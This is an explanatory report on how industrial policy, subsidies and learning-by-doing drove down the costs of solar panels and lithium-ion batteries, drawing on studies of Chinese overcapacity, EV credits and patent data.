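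ITIF used experience curves to estimate what might have happened if 10% of world solar panel production had gone to cadmium telluride from 2007. Cadmium telluride started with far less cumulative production than silicon, so a modest share of the growing market would have doubled its total many times. With a 20% learning rate for both technologies, cadmium telluride panels would have cost 80% less than silicon ones by 2016.

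This result depends heavily on the learning rate. When ITIF instead assumed a 5% market share for cadmium telluride and a 40% learning rate for silicon, silicon was 20% cheaper by 2016. The price of silicon panels fell by about 37% per doubling between 2008 and 2018, although falling profits contributed. The exercise also assumes that production causes costs to fall, and that thin-film companies could have expanded without technical problems. Many of them struggled to manufacture their panels at scale, and a collapse in silicon prices removed much of their expected advantage.

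First Solar, which makes cadmium telluride panels, survived as one of the world's ten largest manufacturers. Thin film clearly worked, but it may not have become a better technology. ITIF concedes that a less subsidised industry might have cut prices more slowly and sold fewer panels.

Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, provide better evidence on innovation outside China. They used solar companies' patents to work out which countries each company expected to sell in, then measured how important those countries were to Chinese exporters. Companies more exposed to Chinese competition filed fewer patents from 2013, and the gap widened over time. Many of these companies presumably relied on sales in Europe, where governments were cutting support at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the decline came from Chinese competition.

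In the same preliminary paper's model, Chinese subsidies speed up the adoption of solar power at first but slow it down in the long run, because they move research to China from the United States, where it is assumed to be more productive. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that this productivity gap has probably changed since the early 2000s, the period their data come from. According to Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, China set no world records for solar cell efficiency before 2005 and now sets almost half of them. A long-run loss is therefore possible but looks less likely than in the model. The decline in patenting outside China seems real, but we can't tell from either study what the missing inventions would have been worth.

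### Forced labour and coal power

Much of the world's polysilicon has come from Xinjiang, a region in western China. The United States and several other governments accuse China of forcing Uyghurs and other minorities there to work, which China denies. Purifying silicon takes a lot of electricity, and plants in Xinjiang have relied heavily on cheap coal power.

If forced labour or coal pollution lowered the price of panels, some of the saving came from harming people who had no say in it. *Ray of Hope?* leaves harm to workers out of its benefit figures. But these practices can't explain most of the fall in price, since silicon from all sources accounted for only 14 cents of the $1.08 cost of making a watt of panels in 2012. Panels usually save more carbon within a few years than their manufacture released, so making them with coal power weakens the climate case for them but doesn't reverse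 it.

### Why companies sell below cost

Chinese investment in factories for solar, batteries and other clean energy technologies rose from $37 billion in 2018 to $189 billion in 2023, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. Solar manufacturers began expanding rapidly in 2020, and new factories kept opening after growth in demand slowed. Polysilicon prices began to fall in the last quarter of 2023, followed by the prices of wafers, cells and modules, as 魏 (2026) explains in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, an article for Yicai.

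During a glut, a manufacturer may lose less by selling below cost than by closing. Suppose a panel costs 12 cents a watt to make, of which 9 cents goes on materials, wages and electricity and 3 cents on the factory and its loans. If the company stops production, it avoids the 9 cents, known as the cash cost, but still owes the 3 cents. At a price of 10 cents, it would lose 2 cents a watt by producing and 3 cents by closing. When many companies keep producing for this reason, prices can stay below full cost for years.

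Some companies went further and sold below cash cost to keep market share. Shi Yonghong, vice-president of a Chinese trade body for machinery exporters, said this was especially common in module exports (胥, 2026, *前三季出货量降12%、金额增7.8%，光伏组件出海低价抢单模式遇拐点？*). Selling below cash cost makes sense only if a company expects its rivals to run out of money first, which takes longer when lenders keep supporting weak companies.

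Nineteen of the 22 main manufacturers 魏 examined lost money in the first nine months of 2026, and the group's combined net loss was 31.4 billion yuan. Six of the largest companies lost about 25 billion yuan between them, or $3.7 billion according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). LONGi, one of the six, has reported a loss for 12 quarters in a row.

Falling demand in China made matters worse. The country installed 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, less than half of what it installed in the same period of 2025. At the end of October the industry held 587,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon, enough for more than six months at the rate manufacturers were using it.

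### The 2026 correction

On 1 April 2026 the Chinese government stopped refunding value-added tax on solar exports. Many countries refund this tax on exports, so the rebate was not necessarily a subsidy, but losing it raised costs for exporters. 胥 reports that China exported 12% fewer watts of modules in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier but earned 7.8% more from them. The average price therefore rose about 23%, from 8.8 to 10.9 cents a watt. Shi attributes the recovery partly to the lost rebate and partly to the government's campaign against price wars.

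The campaign's main difficulty is deciding what counts as selling below cost, because two companies can report different costs for the same panel depending on how they value the factory or the silicon they make themselves. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that regulators are introducing common accounting rules to identify and punish such sales. In effect, this would give each company a price floor at its own cost. A single floor for the whole industry would be simpler, but it would protect inefficient factories if it were high enough to cover their costs. The trade association had already tried to set a common benchmark with its minimum cost guidance in 2024, but some companies ignored it.

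Price rules also leave the surplus factories in place. The government is therefore setting limits on energy use, which take effect in January 2027 and should force some older plants to close. Several large companies had already reduced their losses by the third quarter of 2026. JinkoSolar lost 290 million yuan that quarter, down from 1.7 billion in the second (陆, 2026, *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*). But Trina Solar went from a small profit to a loss of 1.7 billion.

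### Lower costs or larger losses?

Company accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of the recent fall in panel prices came from manufacturers selling below cost. 陆 reports that JinkoSolar shipped 44.6 GW of modules in the first nine months of 2026 and lost 3.4 billion yuan, while LONGi shipped 48.6 GW and lost 4.7 billion. JinkoSolar therefore lost about 1.1 cents a watt and LONGi about 1.4 cents. Export prices averaged 10.9 cents a watt, so the full cost was probably a little over 12 cents a watt.

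In November 2023, when LONGi's losses were just beginning, export prices were 13 to 14 cents. By 2026 they had fallen by about 2.6 cents. Losses of 1.1 to 1.4 cents would account for up to half of that drop, and the rest came from lower costs. The share due to losses was probably larger in late 2025, when panels sold for less than 9 cents.

These figures are approximate because both companies also sell other products, their losses include write-downs of old equipment, and prices in China differ from export prices. The 2026 costs include tax that exporters could previously reclaim, so manufacturing itself may have improved more than estimated.

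Manufacturers' losses matter much less over longer periods. *ITRPV 2026* (Willis, 2026) reports that the solar industry's annual technology roadmap still finds the historic learning curve intact. Such curves usually use prices, so selling at a loss shows up as progress. But modules cost $1.08 a watt to make in 2012 and sold for roughly 8 cents a watt in July 2026, adjusted for inflation. Adding a cent to the 2026 price to cover the losses changes the fall from 93% to 92%.

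## How did electric vehicle policy bring down battery costs?

Solar manufacturers depended on subsidised buyers for much of their growth, but lithium-ion battery makers sold at full price for almost twenty years before mass-market electric cars appeared, because people wanted lighter camcorders, phones and laptops. Much of the fall in battery costs therefore came before governments began subsidising electric car purchases.

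### Batteries for laptops and phones

Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. When a cell discharges, lithium ions move through a liquid from the anode, usually graphite, to the cathode, a compound of lithium and other metals. They move back when the cell is charged.

*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) combined 25 data series on cell prices and found that the real price per kilowatt-hour had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year, with a learning rate of 20%. Earlier studies had produced learning rates from 14% to 30% because they used different price data. Simple projections from those data gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kWh.

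Cells also came to hold more energy for their size, which a price per kilowatt-hour doesn't capture. When Ziegler and Trancik counted this as part of what buyers paid for, their estimate of the learning rate rose to 27%.

Early buyers could afford expensive batteries because they needed very little storage. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) puts the average price of cylindrical cells in the late 1990s at $2,140 per kWh, in 2018 dollars. At that price, the cells for a 50 watt-hour laptop battery cost $107, and the cells for a 60 kWh car would have cost $128,000. In 2010–2015 the average was $260 per kWh, and the same car's cells would have cost about $16,000.

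Complete car battery packs still averaged $1,474 per kWh in 2010, several times the price of laptop cells even after adjusting for inflation. Packs include more than cells, and carmakers were ordering small volumes. Some of the fall since 2010 was therefore probably car batteries catching up with laptop batteries. Tesla avoided part of the problem in its first car, the 2008 Roadster, by wiring together almost 7,000 laptop-type cells.

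### What made the cells cheaper

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method that Kavlak and colleagues had used for solar modules. They compared the cost of making one common size of laptop cell, 18 mm wide and 65 mm long, in the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kWh.

| Change | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More charge stored in the same size of cell | 38% |
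| More of that charge usable | 9.5% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Other cheaper materials and parts | 21% |
| Larger factories and other non-material savings | 14% |
| Less waste and fewer faulty cells | 2% |
| Larger area of metal foil | −2.5% |

Nearly half the saving came from storing more energy in the same type of cell. Its capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 amp-hours, so each steel can and each minute of factory time produced almost twice as much storage. The typical plant also grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year, but how much factories contributed is less certain. Depending on the data, non-material savings account for between 1% and 26% of the fall in cost.

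When the causes are grouped more broadly, research accounts for 54% of the fall, economies of scale for 30% and learning-by-doing for 2%. The other 14% includes changes in metal prices. Advances in chemistry and materials science explain about half of the fall. Ziegler and colleagues tested extreme assumptions, such as crediting all the savings on cathode materials to scale, and research nearly always remained the largest cause. The share for learning-by-doing is low partly because they counted only better yields as learning, and had little data on them.

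Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the biggest contributor after the batteries went on sale. Electronics sales gave companies a reason to pay for some of that research, and governments funded some too, but the study doesn't separate the two. It also ends in 2015 and covers only laptop-type cells, so it can't show what electric car policy achieved.

### How the vehicle policies worked

In 1990 California's air-pollution regulator ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, and 10% by 2003. The batteries of the time weren't good enough, and the regulator repeatedly delayed and weakened the rule. Under a later version, each electric car earned credits according to its range, and carmakers needed credits equal to 4.5% of their sales in 2018, rising to 22% in 2025. A long-range car earned four credits, so a carmaker could meet the 22%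 requirement if only 5.5% of the cars it sold were long-range electric cars.

Carmakers that were short of credits could buy them from those with a surplus. These sales subsidised electric cars without public money, mostly at the expense of companies selling petrol cars and their customers. Tesla earned about $1.6 billion by selling credits under various schemes in 2020, more than twice its net profit.

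The European Union instead limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The target for 2020 and 2021 was about 95 grams per kilometre, adjusted for the weight of the cars. Manufacturers that missed their target were fined €95 per car sold for each gram over it. Such a manufacturer therefore saved €11,400 (120 × €95) by selling an electric car instead of a petrol car that emitted 120 grams per kilometre. Manufacturers can also combine their fleets, and Fiat Chrysler paid Tesla to have their cars counted together.

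American buyers received a federal tax credit of $2,500 plus about $415 for each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity above 4, up to $7,500. A 16 kWh battery qualified for the maximum, so the credit encouraged sales of electric cars but not larger batteries. It also phased out once a manufacturer had sold 200,000 qualifying cars, which hurt the most successful companies. Tesla reached the limit in 2018. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 removed the limit and added rules on where batteries and their minerals came from. Congress later ended the credit for cars bought after September 2025.

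China's central government subsidised electric car buyers until 2022, with payments that rose in steps with driving range. From 2017 it also adjusted the subsidy according to how much energy the battery stored per kilogram. In 2018 a pack with at least 160 watt-hours per kilogram earned 1.2 times the basic amount, and one with 105 to 120 earned 0.6 times. Carmakers could therefore gain thousands of yuan per car by choosing a more energy-dense battery, even if it cost more to make.

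From January 2016 to June 2019, China also limited its subsidies to vehicles with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese. As the government reduced the subsidies, it introduced a credit system similar to California's. From 2019, carmakers needed credits equal to 10% of the number of petrol cars they made or imported, and an electric car could initially earn up to five credits. This moved much of the cost from the government to carmakers.

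### Estimating learning from car prices

Carmakers and battery suppliers keep their contracts secret, so Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, worked backwards from the prices of cars. They collected yearly sales of electric and plug-in hybrid models in the 13 largest markets from 2013 to 2020, along with each model's battery supplier and subsidy. These markets made up 95% of world sales. They split the price of each car into four parts:

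car price = battery cost + cost of the rest of the car + battery supplier's margin + carmaker's margin

They first estimated how buyers respond to prices. On average, a 1% increase in a model's price reduced its sales by 3.5%. From this they could calculate the margin that would maximise a carmaker's profit, and a model of bargaining between carmakers and suppliers gave the supplier's margin. The rest of the price is cost. A regression then separated the cost of the battery from that of the car, using this equation for the cost of a kilowatt-hour:

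battery cost = *a* × *E*^(−*b*) − 32 × *t* + terms for chemistry, factory size and material prices

*E* is the number of cars the supplier has already made batteries for, and *t* is time in years. The $32 a year is progress shared by the whole industry, and *b* measures learning-by-doing.

A supplier with low costs also wins more orders and so gains more experience, which a simple comparison could mistake for the cause of its low costs. Barwick and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of experience using only the part they could predict from subsidies, China's approved-supplier list and other factors unrelated to changes in the supplier's own costs. Suppliers whose customers received generous subsidies gained experience faster, and their batteries also became cheaper faster, as expected if experience lowers costs.

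The estimated learning rate is 7.5%. It would be 13% without a time trend or controls for factory size and carmakers' own experience, and about 9% with the time trend alone. Nordhaus had warned of this kind of exaggeration. Learning-by-doing explains 35.5% of the fall in battery prices from 2014 to 2020, and industry-wide progress explains another 39.9%. The estimate barely changed when the researchers used other bargaining models or controlled for suppliers' patents.

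The estimated learning rate has changed between drafts. It was 8.6% in a November 2024 seminar abstract from EPIC (2024), the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, and is 9.2% in the current version. Both are less than half the 20% or more found by simply comparing prices with total production. According to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, learning explains 42% of the fall in battery costs in the revised version, and industry-wide progress explains 34%.

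Barwick and colleagues' 35.5% estimate covers whatever improves as a particular supplier makes more batteries, including equipment and supply chains, while Ziegler and colleagues' 2% covers only yields. The estimates also cover different periods, and companies had a lot to learn when they opened large car battery factories. When Tesla and Panasonic opened their Nevada factory in 2017, they initially scrapped 80 to 90% of its output and took years to reduce this to 15%. At a scrap rate of 80%, a factory uses five cells' worth of materials for every cell it can sell, compared with less than 1.2 at a scrap rate of 15%.

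The biggest uncertainty is the time trend. Suppliers might learn from each other across the world, but global experience rises so steadily that the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the passage of time. Some of the 39.9% could therefore be learning too. On the other hand, Chinese governments were helping battery companies in other ways during the same years. If the companies on the approved list got cheap land and credit, the estimated effect of experience could include savings from that help.

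### How subsidies and learning reinforce each other

Subsidies increase car sales, which gives battery suppliers more experience. Their costs fall, cars get cheaper and sales rise again. In the January 2025 version, Barwick and colleagues ran their model with and without subsidies and learning. Compared with having neither, subsidies alone raised total sales from 2013 to 2020 by 30%, learning alone raised them by 78%, and both together raised them by 170%. Subsidies therefore increased sales by about 51% when suppliers could learn, compared with 30% when they could not.

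Battery suppliers have too little reason to pay for this learning themselves. In the simulations, CATL, China's largest supplier, received only 22% of the benefit from its own extra experience. The rest went mainly to Chinese carmakers and buyers through lower prices. Panasonic received a similar share from its own experience, but nearly all the rest went to companies and buyers outside Japan.

| Subsidies from | Spending, 2013–2020 | Net worldwide gain | Share kept at home |
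|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.1 billion | $16.5 billion | 49% (with Canada) |
| Europe | $16.4 billion | $11.6 billion | 26% |
| China | $22.3 billion | $32.3 billion | 93% |

The net gain is the benefit to buyers plus companies' profits, minus the cost of the subsidies. Battery suppliers in Japan and South Korea received 28% of the gain from American subsidies. China kept nearly all of the gain from its subsidies because it imported few electric cars and mostly used Chinese batteries. These figures leave out environmental benefits. They also don't fully account for effects on petrol cars, so some of the profits may have just moved from one part of the car industry to another.

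### What China's approved-supplier list did

In the model, the part of Chinese battery suppliers' costs that depended on experience was $750 per kWh in 2014, compared with $650 for South Korean suppliers and $550 for Japanese ones. The Chinese suppliers caught up with the South Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020.

The approved-supplier list raised Chinese suppliers' sales by an estimated 24% from 2016 to 2020 and cut foreign suppliers' sales by 14%. Chinese suppliers gained $3.2 billion in profits, while Chinese car buyers lost $0.8 billion to higher prices. Chinese carmakers lost money at first, when some had to switch to more expensive local batteries, but gained from 2018 as those batteries got cheaper.

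Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America together lost $5.9 billion, partly because Japanese and South Korean suppliers had fewer orders to learn from. These losses were larger than China's gains, so the list left the world worse off over these years. The data stop in 2020, and the list may look better over a longer period because Chinese batteries have since become the cheapest in the world.

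Barwick and colleagues estimate that the same list would have made China itself worse off if the government had introduced it five years later, because foreign suppliers would have been further ahead and there would have been less left to learn. Shanjun Li, one of Barwick's co-authors, notes that the United States, the European Union and India have since adopted policies to favour local production. The researchers expect the American rules to have short-run effects similar to those of the delayed Chinese list.

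### The cost of raw materials

However efficient a battery factory becomes, it still has to buy lithium, graphite, copper and cathode metals. Materials and parts already made up 80% of the cost of a laptop cell by the early 2010s, according to Ziegler and colleagues. Even free labour, electricity and machines would have saved only 20%. Material prices limit how far battery costs can fall, and mass production can raise those prices if demand for metals grows faster than mines can supply them.

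The minimum cost of a battery depends on metal prices. A battery needs roughly 0.6 kg of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour, which cost about $50 when the price approached 600,000 yuan a tonne in late 2022. Tian Qingjun, a senior vice-president at the storage company Envision, told 陆 that the price had recently fallen from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. At those prices, the lithium cost fell from about $19 to $7 per kWh. He expected the drop to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%.

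Manufacturers can also lower the minimum cost of a battery by changing the cathode. Most electric cars in 2020 used cathodes containing nickel and cobalt, which are expensive. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) needs neither, but it stores less energy per kilogram. LFP's share of the market rose from 6% in 2020 to 40% in 2023. Engineers made up for some of the extra weight by packing cells more tightly, and many drivers didn't need the longest range.

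McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, credits LFP, long-term contracts and hedging with helping to keep battery prices down in 2025, when cobalt and lithium became more expensive. Higher metal prices had pushed pack prices up in 2022, when more batteries contained nickel and cobalt. Some LFP cells for grid storage sold for as little as $36 per kWh in 2025, so their materials presumably cost less than that, unless manufacturers were selling surplus stock at a loss. China made more than twice as many storage cells that year as the whole world installed.

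LFP batteries don't protect buyers from changes in lithium prices, and more supply contracts now link battery prices to raw material costs, according to Energy-Storage.news. Sodium-ion batteries, which some companies are starting to mass-produce, use no lithium.

Policy didn't always favour the cheapest batteries. China's bonus for energy density encouraged carmakers to use nickel-based batteries rather than cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) ones, and LFP recovered as the subsidies shrank. Rewarding range or density makes sense if the aim is better cars, but the bonus probably delayed the switch to the cheapest chemistry.

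### How much credit does policy deserve?

Vehicle policy contributed little to the improvements in laptop cells before 2010. California's early mandate encouraged work on electric cars, but carmakers' main electric models in the 1990s used older lead-acid and nickel-metal hydride batteries. Public money still helped, because governments funded lithium-ion research from the early 1990s.

Electronics could not have supported the later growth in battery production. A 60 kWh electric car needs as much battery capacity as 1,200 laptops, so the roughly 200 million laptops sold in a typical year need about as much as 170,000 cars. Without a large market for electric cars, companies would have had far less reason to build today's battery factories.

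Tesla shows that some people would buy electric cars for their own sake, but its growth also depended on policy. It received a $465 million government loan in 2010, its customers received tax credits, and it sold regulatory credits to other carmakers. Its sales therefore don't show how many cars it would have sold without government help.

Subsidies also deserve credit for only part of the 35.5% that comes from learning, because suppliers would have gained much of that experience anyway. In the simulations, subsidies increased total sales by about 51%. In a separate summary, Barwick and colleagues attribute 45% of sales to subsidies, which would mean an increase of about 82%. At a 7.5% learning rate, increases of this size lower the experience-related part of battery costs by only 5 to 7%. That is at most about $50 per kWh on average, in a period when costs fell by at least $400.

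That rough calculation probably understates the overall effect of policy. It leaves out any research and larger factories that the extra sales encouraged, which the model counts separately from learning. It also leaves out mandates and fleet limits. Carmakers in the model don't pay fines or trade credits, so some sales that appear to have happened without subsidies may have been due to these rules. But the calculation could overstate what subsidies did in Europe, because a carmaker that had to sell a certain number of electric cars to avoid a fine would have cut their prices if there had been no subsidy.

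The estimates also exclude most of the market's growth. The model covers eight years and about 9 million electric cars, but people worldwide bought 14 million in 2023 alone.

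## Did subsidising purchases do more than funding research?

Germany spent far more on subsidising people who bought solar panels than on research to improve the panels. Its public research budget for any single renewable technology never exceeded about $120 million a year between 1990 and 2009 (Böhringer, Cuntz and colleagues, 2014, *The Impacts of Feed-in Tariffs on Innovation*). In 2007 alone, German consumers paid €1.47 billion more for solar power than it was worth on the wholesale market. Supporters of demand-pull policy think this kind of spending made panels cheap, while supporters of technology-push think more of the money should have gone to research.

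### Why markets underfund both

A company that invents a better solar cell keeps only part of the benefit, because competitors copy the idea and customers pay less. It therefore does less research than would be worthwhile for society, which is the usual argument for public research funding.

One argument for subsidising customers is that coal and gas plants don't pay for most of the damage their emissions cause, so clean power has too few customers. Another is that manufacturers learn by producing, and much of the benefit goes to others. The battery maker CATL, for example, kept only about a fifth of the gain from its extra experience.

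*Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (Baum, Lööf and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Swedish Agency for Growth Policy Analysis, describes two further obstacles. Companies tend to build on what they already know, which in energy has mostly been fossil fuels. Young companies also struggle to borrow for research, because the results are uncertain and they have little to offer as security.

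*Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) reports that energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1% of their revenue on research, compared with 10 to 15% in information technology and pharmaceuticals. A company can charge more for a better phone, but electricity from a better solar panel is the same as any other electricity.

These arguments justify spending more on both research and subsidies for buyers, but they don't show how to divide the money. ITIF (2011) argued that subsidies for buyers mainly encourage existing companies to make small, safe improvements, and that clean energy needed bigger advances. Solar panels have since become more than 90% cheaper and still use silicon wafers, so small improvements lowered prices much more than this argument suggested. But many of these improvements relied on research from decades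 earlier.

### Did larger markets lead to more inventions?

Californian wind power is the best-known case against relying on subsidised demand. In the 1980s, state and federal subsidies made wind farms profitable and created a multi-billion-dollar market. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) identified the most important inventions by how often later inventors cited their patents. Inventors filed far fewer of these highly cited patents just as the market took off.

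Almost all of the decline was in alternatives to the design that came to dominate, which has three blades facing into the wind. Wind farm operators still learned to choose better sites and run turbines better, and the cost of Californian wind power eventually fell tenfold without a radical change in design. Progress could perhaps have been faster. Early studies correctly predicted that turbines would need to exceed 1 MW to compete, but manufacturers took about three decades to reach that size.

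The timing makes it hard to blame the subsidies for the fall in inventions. Governments emphasised research in the 1970s and switched to supporting buyers in the 1980s, so inventors may have stopped because they lost research money. They may also have stopped looking for alternatives because they had found a good design.

Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues studied nine solar manufacturers and interviewed 16 industry experts for *The two faces of market support* (2013). They concluded that growing markets led companies to spend more on exploring new technology, but that companies with mature products shifted their balance towards expanding production of what they already had. Suppose a subsidy boom leads a manufacturer to raise its annual spending on research from $10 million to $20 million, and on production lines from $20 million to $180 million. Its research spending has doubled, but has fallen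 from a third of its investment to a tenth. Nine case studies can show how such a shift happens, but not how large it was across the industry.

Other researchers have tried to measure the effect by comparing countries. An influential 2010 paper by Johnstone, Haščič and Popp compared solar patents in more than 20 countries from 1978 to 2003. It concluded that feed-in tariffs were needed to encourage invention in expensive technologies such as solar, while broader policies worked better for technologies already close to competitive. But the paper had left out the control for permanent differences between New Zealand and the other countries. A 2017 erratum corrected this, which reduced the estimated effect of research spending by 58 to 73% and the effect of tariffs by 26 to 62%, depending on the model. The tariff effect remained statistically significant in two of the three models.

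Stephan Bruns and Martin Kalthaus, who had found the error, then tested whether the results depended on how researchers count patents. For their 2020 paper, *Flexibility in the selection of patent counts*, they combined 51 ways of searching for solar patents with six standards of patent quality to produce 306 counts. They used each count to rerun the 2010 study and a 2012 study by Peters and colleagues that measured demand by installed capacity. When they used only search methods designed for the technology being studied, research funding and demand were both nearly always associated with more patents, but the size of the effects varied enormously.

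The table converts several estimates into the change in solar patents associated with a tariff that is 10 cents per kWh higher. The German figures use euro cents, and the others use US cents.

| Estimate | Change in solar patents |
|---|---|
| Johnstone and colleagues, original | +46% to +52% |
| Johnstone and colleagues, corrected | +17% to +36% |
| Bruns and Kalthaus, 90 ways of counting solar patents | −48% to +52% |
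| Böhringer and colleagues, Germany 2000–2009 | +27% (95% range −10% to +79%) |

Böhringer and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the German tariff had no significant effect on solar patents. But their best estimate is in the middle of the corrected international range. Their 45 observations, covering five technologies over about a decade, are too few to distinguish a useful effect from none.

The published version of their work, *The impact of the German feed-in tariff scheme on innovation* (Böhringer, Cuntz and colleagues, 2017), found instead that German tariffs since 1991 had encouraged invention, but that the expensive scheme introduced in 2000 did not have a significantly different effect from the cheaper one before it. They warned against defending the later scheme on innovation grounds alone. That warning is reasonable if innovation means patents across all renewables, but the comparison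 is less useful for solar, because the 1990s tariff of about 9 cents was far too low to create a solar market.

Baum and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence for research funding. They analysed about 7,000 energy patents from more than 2,000 companies in 12 European countries, and estimated each company's exposure to national policies from where it had protected its patents. For example, if a company had 70% of its patents in Germany and 30% in France, German policy counted for 70% of its exposure. Between 1990 and 2015, companies more exposed to solar research subsidies filed more solar patents, while those more exposed to solar feed-in tariffs filed fewer.

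The paper reports that a typical difference in exposure to research subsidies (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.10 extra solar patents per company each year, but its published figures imply about 0.026. The effect is still substantial, since the average company had only 0.022 solar patents a year.

Readers can't work out how large the negative effect of tariffs was, because the summary statistics for tariffs are identical to those for companies' past patents, apparently by mistake. Baum and colleagues also say that direct public investment increased patenting, but their preferred model shows no effect. They describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

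### Why the studies seem to disagree

A market can grow while the tariff falls. Germany's average solar tariff fell from 51.8 cents in 2006 to 43 cents in 2009, but yearly installations more than quadrupled because panels became cheaper. German solar patents also rose sharply in these years. A study that uses the tariff rate to measure demand can therefore show support weakening while the market is booming. When Böhringer and colleagues used installed capacity instead, they found a positive effect for renewables overall, although the effect for solar alone remained uncertain.

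Patents and experience curves also measure different things. A company might patent a new cell design but never manufacture it cheaply, or it might patent nothing and still cut its costs by building a factory ten times as large, buying glass in bulk and breaking fewer wafers. Larger factories were the biggest source of savings on solar modules after 2001, so counting patents would leave out much of what subsidised demand achieved.

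Demand in one country may lead to inventions in another. Böhringer and colleagues could have missed such inventions because they counted only patents first filed in Germany, while much of the German tariff's money went to Chinese manufacturers. Peters and colleagues (2012) found that installations elsewhere on the same continent were associated with more patents at home. Installation methods seem to spread less easily. In *Local demand-pull policy and energy innovation*, Gao and Rai (2019) studied Chinese patents for the parts of small solar systems other than the panels, and found that only local demand significantly increased them. This fits the evidence that installation costs still differ widely between countries, while module improvements spread worldwide.

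Companies also have to believe that support will last before they invest in new designs. A developer can build a solar farm within a year, so even a brief subsidy can be worth building for. But a new cell design can take many years to get from the laboratory to the factory, and a company won't pay to develop one if it expects its customers to disappear. Spain's boom lasted little more than a year. The German tariff was more reliable, but its 20-year guarantee protected the owners of panels, not the manufacturers, who still had to guess how many panels Germans would buy the following year.

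The effect of research funding may depend on how mature the technology is. In one model, Böhringer and colleagues found that German public research funding was associated with more patents in the 1990s but had no clear effect after 2000. However, the difference between the two estimates is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The wider literature is more favourable to demand-pull policies than the individual studies above suggest. Grubb and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and found that demand increased patenting in all but a few cases. They also concluded that large-scale deployment mainly caused lower costs rather than resulting from them. That seems a little too confident, because in the best evidence from wartime factories and car batteries, a large share of the fall in cost was associated with general progress over time, and researchers could not say how much of that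 progress was due to demand.

More importantly, Grubb and colleagues left out studies that looked only at public research, and they did not try to compare the two kinds of policy. Their review makes a strong case that demand helps, but it can't show that it helps more than research. Zachmann, Serwaah and Peruzzi (2014), in *When and how to support renewables*, found that the two kinds of policy work better together.

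Subsidised demand probably did more than public research to lower solar prices after 2000, because it paid for the growth in factories, but it may not have achieved more per euro. In 2007 Germany spent at least ten times as much on subsidies for solar buyers as it had ever spent on solar research in a year, so even a much larger total effect could be poor value. None of these studies compares what the same amount of money would have achieved if spent on subsidies or on research.

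The effects of the two policies are also harder to separate once a product is on sale. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to research, but companies did some of that research because they expected to sell more panels.

### Did subsidies lock the industry into silicon?

Hoppmann and colleagues warn that subsidies for buyers can cause technological lock-in, where an early lead keeps one technology dominant even though another would have been better with the same support. Companies with mature products can use a growing market to cut their manufacturing costs quickly, while companies with new designs are still trying to get them to work.

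The formula for buy-down cost shows how much harder this can make it for a new technology to enter the market. Suppose a new kind of panel costs $2 a watt after the first 0.1 GW and has a 20% learning rate. If silicon panels sell for $1 a watt, the new panel needs about $0.2 billion in support to match that price. If they sell for 10 cents, it needs about $52 billion, and manufacturers have to make 1,100 GW of it before it can compete. Few investors would pay for that, even if the new panel might eventually cost 5 cents.

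But crystalline silicon was already dominant before the large subsidies began. Gambhir and colleagues note that it has held around 90% or more of the market since solar panels first went on sale. It had a head start because solar companies could use the chip industry's methods.

Subsidies at first helped thin film, silicon's main rival. German feed-in tariffs paid for electricity from any kind of panel, and thin film gained market share in the mid-2000s while purified silicon was scarce. Chinese governments, however, supported an industry that made almost nothing but silicon panels. The argument that subsidies locked the industry into silicon therefore applies better to Chinese support for factories than to European support for buyers.

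The alternatives also had to compete with silicon, which was still improving. The efficiency of silicon modules has nearly tripled since 1980. Laboratory cells exceeded 20% efficiency long before typical factory-made modules did, so manufacturers had plenty of room to improve their modules without switching to another material.

Ribbon silicon is an example of how this could make a promising idea less useful. Manufacturers pulled a thin sheet of silicon straight from the melt, which avoided the waste from sawing. It reached almost 6% of the market in 2001, but Gambhir and colleagues report that production ended in 2013. By then, sawn wafers were thinner and silicon was a small part of a module's cost. Using less silicon was still worthwhile, but the savings were too small to make up for any large drawback.

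None of this rules out lock-in, because we don't know what thin-film panels would cost today if companies had made as many of them as silicon ones. But silicon's head start and continued improvement explain its success at least as well as subsidies that favoured the wrong technology do. Governments can reduce the risk of lock-in by funding both research on alternatives and small trial markets for them. Holding back a cheap technology until its rivals catch up would also preserve variety, but it would be expensive.

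### Research first, then a growing market

Gambhir and colleagues recommend paying for research until a product is ready for the market, then supporting customers so that manufacturers can expand. They point to the Flat-Plate Solar Array project, which began in the mid-1970s under NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It cut the cost of making modules more than fivefold and helped establish designs similar to today's. Later subsidies for buyers gave companies a reason to build large, automated factories for those designs.

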